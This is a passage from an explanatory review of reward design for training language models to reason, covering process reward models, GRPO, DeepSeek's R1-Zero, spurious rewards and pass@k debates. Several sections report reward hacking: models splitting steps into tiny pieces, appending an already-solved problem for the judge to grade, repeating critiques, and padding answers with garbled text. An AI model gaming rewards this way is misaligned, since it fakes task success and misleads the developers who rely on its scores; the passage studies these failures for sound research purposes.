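Wang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had left out. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, with a reward either after each step or only at the end of the solution.

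| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step rewards did slightly better in all four comparisons. But both kinds of reward came from learned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether step rewards would also work better in reinforcement learning than rewards from a program that checks the answer.

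### What continuation labels get wrong

When the model continues the solution, it can correct the discount to 12, which is 25% of 48, and reach the right answer. The step with the wrong discount then gets a hard label of 1. On a difficult problem, a correct step can get 0 because the model can't finish the solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that these labels measure the chance of future success rather than whether the current step is correct.

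The Alibaba team trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In ProcessBench, the model has to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one, and the F1 score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, the reward model picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and the table shows the average accuracy over seven sets of problems.

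| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors despite being the fewest. On the new data, asking a language model to judge each step also worked better than using continuations. The order was quite different when the reward models picked solutions, and none of them beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Picking solutions is a poor test of step judgement because only the final answer counts. A reward model may lose a point for correctly marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The results of Lightman and colleagues also call for some caution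 because they relied on the same kind of test.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by keeping only solutions where continuations and a judging model agreed on the location of the error. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on such data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% when choosing among eight solutions. When a solution had a right answer but a wrong step, as in the pen problem with two errors, the model found the error 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for a model of the same size trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

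### Why DeepSeek left step rewards out of R1

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, early in its work on R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the reasons from DeepSeek's report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in it, without doing what it was meant to encourage. Retraining the scoring model made the process more complicated.

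For reasoning problems, the company therefore used rules that checked the answer and its format. It did use a learned reward for helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* shows that this reward kept rising during training while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is only indirect evidence against process reward models, because the reward model scored helpfulness rather than individual steps.

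*ScalePRM* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. When part of the reward was the share of steps that were correct, the trained models split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with four correct steps out of five scores 0.8. Splitting the correct steps until there are 19 out of 20 raises the score to 0.95, even though the mistake and the wrong answer are the same. Another version of the reward gave each correct step less credit when a solution had more steps, so models put the whole solution into one step. Some also ended their response with a different problem that they had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test fell to nearly zero.

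A similar thing happened in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a judge to write critiques like those written by people. Late in training, the reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the final verdict fell, because the judge kept writing the same critique. Developers can patch such flaws by penalizing extra steps or checking for repetition, but they have to discover each flaw first. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates checks against a known answer as the most resistant to hacking and step scores as more prone to rewarding length. It finds step scores better for guiding a search, where software must choose which partial solution to extend.

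### Denser rewards in practice

The main argument for step rewards is that they carry more information. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, an answer check scores every attempt 0, but step rewards can still give a higher score to the attempt that got furthest.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) tested this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on GSM8K with GRPO. A program compared each calculation with the ones in the human-written solution, so no learned process reward model was needed. The runs differed only in the balance between the step reward and the answer reward. The table also shows how many reasoning traces, in a sample of 45 questions, were free of contradictions and unsupported jumps.

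| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

Training on steps alone gave 10 points higher accuracy than training on answers alone. It also made the reasoning less valid by Palandye and colleagues' own figures, although they say the reverse. Only 22% of those traces were valid, and they contained the most unnecessary steps. The mix with 90% of the weight on steps did well on both accuracy and validity. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so the step reward partly rewarded the answer too. The method also needs a written solution to every training problem, and it can penalise a valid solution that takes another route.

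*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that a much smaller amount of step-level feedback helped. On logic problems that require inferring an explanation from observations, training on answers alone left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. Putting 20% of the weight on matching the steps of a reference solution reversed the decline.

A denser reward helps only if it measures the right thing. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared two rewards for training Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. One rewarded exact answers, plus a little for format. The other was a mixture that also gave credit for near misses, fluent text and signs of reasoning such as mathematical symbols. The exact reward led to 40% accuracy and the mixture to 28%. This is weak evidence, because each reward had only one run and 100 test problems, but it seems fairly clear that the mixture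 did worse because the model quickly raised its fluency score and hardly improved its answers.

In *VeriGate* (2026), the answer check determines when step scores can influence training. He and Li propose a step score that needs no separate reward model. After each step, they append a phrase that introduces the answer and measure how much the step raised the probability of the correct answer. This score takes far less compute than their estimates from 128 continuations, but correlates only weakly with them (0.25 in successful solutions and 0.21 in failed ones).

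### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary process reward model scores a step without writing anything first, so it has the same limit on sequential computation as a model that answers immediately. A reward model that writes out its check can redo the calculation before scoring the step. *R-PRM* (2025) builds a process reward model that works this way.

The ProcessBench results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model judge steps. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 with only a prompt, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for the team's own 7-billion-parameter reward model. Among open models, QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length, scored 71.5, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2. The models differ in other ways, but the pattern weakens DeepSeek's objection that steps are too hard to judge. It is weaker evidence against the objection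 about reward hacking, because the judge in *ScalePRM* was also a language model that generated its verdicts.

### Rubrics for tasks without an answer key

People can often say what a good travel plan or research report should contain. A rubric is a list of such criteria, and a judging model decides which of them a response meets. A rubric for a travel plan might give 5 points for staying within the budget, 3 for using trains that run on the travel dates, and 2 for leaving enough time for connections. A plan that fails only the train criterion would get a reward of 7/10.

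*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained a model on medicine and science using rubrics written for each question, which worked better than asking a judge for one overall score. Rubrics can also cover the work that leads to a response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes ARBOR, a method for agents that search for information. ARBOR keeps a store of reusable rubrics and adds the process scores they produce to the ordinary reward.

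Rubrics are easier to inspect than a learned score, but models can exploit them too, especially if they give credit for what a response includes and never deduct any. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* first rewarded its critique-writing judge for covering as many points from human critiques as possible. The judge learned to write a huge number of critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

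## How does reinforcement learning on checked answers teach reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for answers that pass a program's check, without showing it how to solve the problems. Even so, some models trained this way have begun to write much longer solutions, check their work and go back when an approach fails. Much of the open research uses an algorithm called GRPO, whose details affect what a model learns.

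### One training step of GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict what reward a partly written response will get. This takes a lot of memory and computing power. It's also especially difficult for long reasoning, as *DeepSeek-R1* points out, because the model may later reject what it has written so far. GRPO needs no such network, because it compares each response with other responses to the same question:

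1. The current model writes a group of responses to one question. DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1.
2. A program gives each response a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. (In *DeepSeekMath*, a trained reward model gave the scores.)
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
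4. Training raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in the others.

For response i, with reward rᵢ in a group of G, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

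| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard question has a large effect, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common with hard questions. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight responses are wrong 92% of the time, and even a group of 64 has no correct response 53% of the time. The model also learns nothing from questions it always answers correctly. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response.

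Like *STaR*, GRPO trains a model on its own correct solutions, but it also uses the wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* compared several methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked better when they came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model, and GRPO worked better still. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. Lowering the probability of a wrong response leaves more probability for the alternatives, some of which are correct.

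### How clipping limits each update

Apart from the KL penalty, GRPO maximises an average of one term per token. For token t in response i, the term is

$$J_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

GRPO adds up the terms in each response, divides by the response's length, and then averages over the responses in the group. In the formula, ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. This ratio starts at 1 and changes because developers usually make several updates before collecting new responses. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 updates.

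The clip function limits how far those updates can go. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a right response started with a probability of 0.10. Raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the token were in a wrong response, the same would happen once its probability fell below 0.08.

Clipping keeps training stable, but it also slows the learning of rare tokens. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.001 reaches its limit at 0.0012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. If a base model rarely writes the words that begin a check, a tight limit slows it from learning to write them more often. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold. The company found that lower values could hurt performance and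 higher ones could make training unstable.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of AIME 2024, while GPT-4o averaged 12% (9% in a table in the same announcement). A majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer, but each equal gain required multiplying the computation.

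According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI's announcement didn't explain exactly what the company had rewarded. The company also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, so outside researchers could see the results but not reproduce the method. The improvement was uneven. People strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural language tasks.

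### DeepSeek's R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the method it used to train R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and applied reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning first. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

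During 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. On MATH, accuracy on easier problems soon reached 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Average response length grew steadily, although length wasn't part of the reward. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, which would cost roughly $202,000 at $2 per chip per hour, excluding the base model's pretraining.

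Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "check" and "however", also became five to seven times as common in the responses. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to re-examine its steps. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a sign that the model developed new ways of reasoning. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

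R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, because the reward for correct answers didn't depend on the language of the steps. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions. It scored 46.6 on the IF-Eval test, compared with 83.3 for R1, which went through several further stages of training.

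### Where checking and backtracking come from

Rewarding right answers can make a reasoning habit more common even if the habit itself isn't rewarded. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its solutions, and is right 40% of the time when it checks and 20% when it doesn't. Checked solutions then make up 18% of the right answers, so training on right answers makes checking more common. The next round starts with a higher share of checked solutions, and the share keeps growing. But if the model never checks its work, there are no checked solutions to reinforce.

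Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much the starting habits matter. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with PPO instead of GRPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

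The researchers counted four habits in the models' responses:

- **Verification:** checking a result.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** dividing the problem into smaller parts.
- **Backward chaining:** working backwards from the target.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. Even Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, rarely backtracked. Qwen's scores rose as verification and backtracking became more common. Later in training, it wrote fewer comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another.

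To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples to show particular habits. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Priming with empty chains of thought, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length alone didn't help. In models primed with all four habits, verification and backtracking became more common during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined.

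Priming worked just as well when all the examples had wrong answers. The examples only had to make useful habits common enough for the reward to reinforce, because Llama could then learn from its rewards which attempts succeeded. In experiments by Chandra and colleagues, deeply flawed solutions made Gemma-2-2B worse, but that model had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

Priming with Countdown examples might teach habits that work only in Countdown, so the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for showing the same habits. Llama's improvement during reinforcement learning then matched Qwen's. The experiments used small models and one puzzle, but their results fit DeepSeek's account of its own base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained a large amount of reasoning, including some web pages with answers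 written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, but its pretraining data probably contained many examples of checking and backtracking.

### When random rewards also work

Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards can raise a model's score on a math benchmark. This is surprising if models learn from having their answers checked, because a random reward raises the probability of any given response as often as it lowers it, so the updates should roughly cancel out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

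Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Because the upper limit restricts rare tokens but not very common ones, even random rewards can push a model towards what it already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems. Similarly, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. But code can't explain every case, because in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) a Llama model that almost never wrote code, before or after training, also benefited from faulty rewards on two types of task.

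*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments included a coin-flip reward, a reward for any wrong answer, and a reward for matching a common wrong answer. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Leakage would also explain why the gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

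*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen models that seem to switch them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains on models outside the Qwen family. That work argued that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and suggested the strength of the starting model as an explanation. The review considers the question open because the experiments use different prompts, clipping and models.

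Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for R1-Zero's results because it scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics contest held after the base model's training data ended in July 2024.

### Ring-Zero and training at a larger scale

Few groups can afford to repeat DeepSeek's experiment at its original size. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger one in *Ring-Zero*, using a base model from Ant Group with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 63 billion for each token. They used no human-written reasoning traces in post-training, though the problems still needed reference answers. When the answers became too varied for simple rules to check, another language model compared each response with the reference.

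The researchers began with reinforcement learning, raising the maximum response length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in stages. They then collected the model's shortest correct traces, had the model cut redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened traces. Two more rounds of reinforcement learning followed. The last round trained the model to work within three length limits, depending on the system prompt. HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is harder than AIME for most of these models.

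| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning on its own shortened traces | 88.1% | 71.2% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 78.1% |
| Third, short mode (about 2,400 tokens) | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Third, medium mode (about 8,100 tokens) | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| Third, long mode (about 20,800 tokens) | 91.4% | 78.4% |

GPT-5.5, the best model in the paper's comparison, scored 98.3% on AIME 2026. Size made a large difference within one model family. A model with 104 billion parameters reached 72% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 training steps, while a larger one reached 89% after 3,600. The larger model also began to organise its solutions clearly and check them without the special reward that the smaller one needed.

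Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts, rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. They call the early period discovery, because the model began to solve problems it hadn't solved before, and the later period sharpening, because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. They expect pretraining to limit what the model can eventually solve, since reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical concept that was absent from the base model's training. Researchers disagree about whether the early gains are new abilities. A problem that the model solves once in several thousand attempts can easily look unsolvable in a test of 1,024 attempts.

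Some of the model's new habits came from its data and its reward rather than from good mathematics. Its reasoning included swearing, "brain fart" and "nailed it", which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet forums in the pretraining data. When a response approached the length limit, the model sometimes stopped reasoning and guessed, because a guess had a higher expected reward than an unfinished response, which received none. With a looser format rule, the smaller model added endless garbled text after its answer and still received the reward. The researchers fixed this by requiring the response to end right after the answer.

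Training at this scale was also fragile. The program that generated responses and the one that updated the model gave slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In tests on the smaller model, this mismatch caused training to collapse after about 800 steps, and correcting the ratio ρ for it solved the problem. Variants of GRPO that gave rare tokens more influence learned faster but were less stable.

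### Is longer reasoning an artefact of the formula?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that GRPO itself may make wrong responses longer, so the growing length of R1-Zero's responses may not be a sign of deeper reasoning. The objective divides each response's contribution by its length. In the example with two right answers out of eight, a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 5,000 tokens long, its penalty per token is a tenth of what it would be at 500 tokens, so training discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. The effect is reversed for right responses, because a short one gets more credit per token. On hard questions most responses are wrong, so the push towards length can dominate.

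*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar effect with a simpler training method, which produced longer responses when it used both right and wrong attempts than when it used only right ones. Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and gets similar results with fewer tokens. It also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. The absolute values of the advantages in a group with one right answer out of eight add up to 66% of the total for a group with four right answers when the division is included, and 44% when it is removed.

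The correction may affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right responses with training on wrong ones, and accuracy followed the same pattern under standard GRPO and the corrected version.

Contrary to what Liu and colleagues would predict, Tang and colleagues found that their smaller model's responses grew when the loss did not divide by length and stayed the same length when it did. The loss formula can produce both effects. Without the division, a long correct response contributes more in total than a short one. Training therefore favours longer responses if longer attempts succeed more often, as they probably do when a base model starts out with very short answers. The experiments used different models and algorithms, so neither shows which effect is stronger in general.

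Much of the extra length in *Ring-Zero* was wasted. Responses kept growing even on questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Doubling the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 made the smaller model's responses nearly twice as long but barely raised the reward. The trillion-parameter model did need some of the extra length. Going from about 2,400 tokens to 8,100 raised its AIME 2026 score by 22 points, but going from there to 20,800 added less than one point on AIME and four on the harder HMMT problems.

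## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select among existing ones?

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can reward only solutions that the model already writes occasionally, so it might make the model more reliable without teaching it to solve anything new. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at the same problems before and after this training. With enough attempts, the earlier model often solves as many problems as the later one, which suggests that the training mostly selects among existing abilities. But the test has weaknesses, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a new ability.

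### What pass@k measures

With one attempt per problem, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. With hundreds of attempts, it estimates how many problems a model can solve at all.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems once in 100 tries on average. Its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that it fails a given problem 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. After training, the model solves seven of the problems 90% of the time and the other three never. Its pass@1 is now 63%, but its pass@256 is only 70%. The base model overtakes it at about 120 attempts per problem. The trained model is still the better choice for a single answer, even though it can no longer solve three of the problems.

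Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so pass@2 is 50%.

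### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and to Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

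They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a run of GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection at olympiad level.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

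Accuracy on a single attempt rose throughout the run, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, slowly fell. The losses were small compared with the gains, and three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on new problems. The results are therefore better evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve than that training narrowed this range.

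Comparing individual problems supports this reading. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Its training data included solutions from DeepSeek-R1 that it would not have found alone.

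### Lucky guesses

Someone who made 1,024 random guesses between 0 and 999 at an AIME problem would have a 64% chance of guessing the answer at least once. Language models don't guess this evenly, but a model that gives many different wrong answers is more likely to reach the right one by luck than a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Large values of k may therefore overstate what base models can do, because their answers vary more.

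Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with under 5% accuracy. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

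Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning continued to solve more problems than its base model as the number of attempts rose to 1,024.

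They also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But the proof is equally consistent with selection among existing abilities, because it assumes that the model already produces some correct reasoning.

Another solution is to require a minimum success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. In the ten-problem example, with τ at 50%, the base model scores 0% and the trained model 70%. This measure excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes real solutions that the model finds only rarely, which are the ones that matter for judging whether training adds anything new.

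### Does longer training help?

*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) became the best-known case for the view that reinforcement learning can add abilities. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models had time to explore. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it for much longer. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) describes the method as GRPO with a KL penalty whose reference model was periodically reset, so that the trained model could keep moving away from its starting point without losing variety in its outputs.

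Wu and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the ProRL paper, then tested the trained models on about 3,400 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail all 8,192 attempts in about 37% of tests. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is probably real. Gains and losses were both very small for the 14-billion-parameter models, which came from other developers.

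The effect varied greatly between tasks, as some of the puzzles show:

- **Colouring graphs:** ProRL solved 96% of the hard puzzles on the first attempt, and its starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them.
- **Counting legs:** ProRL was ahead by 28% to 4% on the first attempt, but behind by 30% to 40% after 1,024.
- **A larger graph-colouring task and two other puzzles:** the first version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that the researchers tried.

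The last group is evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It fits the early rise in pass@1024 in the *Ring-Zero* experiment. It also suggests that gains are more likely on tasks that earlier training covered poorly, though three puzzles aren't enough to establish this.

### A curriculum with help from a teacher

Because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, the problems that could extend a model's abilities often contribute nothing to its training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems usable. Their method has three steps, which they ran three times:

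1. The current model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the model needed, and put those it never solved in a group of their own.
2. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at the edge of the model's ability, and the model learns from these by supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of difficulty chosen to include hard problems as well as enough solvable ones to give a useful reward.

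The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In most cases, pass@k rose at both small and large k, so the models solved new problems as well as becoming more reliable. The table gives some of the pass@256 scores.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary RL | Curriculum |
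|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

These gains don't show that reinforcement learning alone adds abilities, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge. The experiment had no version with the teacher's solutions but without GRPO, so it can't separate the effects of the solutions from those of GRPO.

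The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH-500 on the first attempt in this paper, but 34.5% in the tests by Yue and colleagues. A recent 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student solved 15.2%, whereas an older, slightly smaller one scored 92.8% in DeepSeek's own tests. Something in the setup, perhaps a short limit on responses, probably held these models back, and some of the improvement may come from learning to work within it. The single-attempt scores are also uncertain, because the paper gives both 63.9% and 46.1% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B after the curriculum, and the higher figure matches the model's score with two attempts.

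### Sharpening a base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour its best existing solutions, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They raised the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescaled the results:

$$p_{\text{sharp}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

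Sharpening complete solutions is different from lowering the temperature, a common setting that makes likely tokens even more likely, one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, six continuations are equally likely, so each complete solution has a probability of 10%. After B, there is only one continuation, so that solution has a probability of 40%. With α at 4, sampling at the equivalent low temperature picks A 84% of the time. Sharpening complete solutions picks B 98% of the time, because B leads to the most likely solution. A follow-up with the same short title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), explains that the method favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

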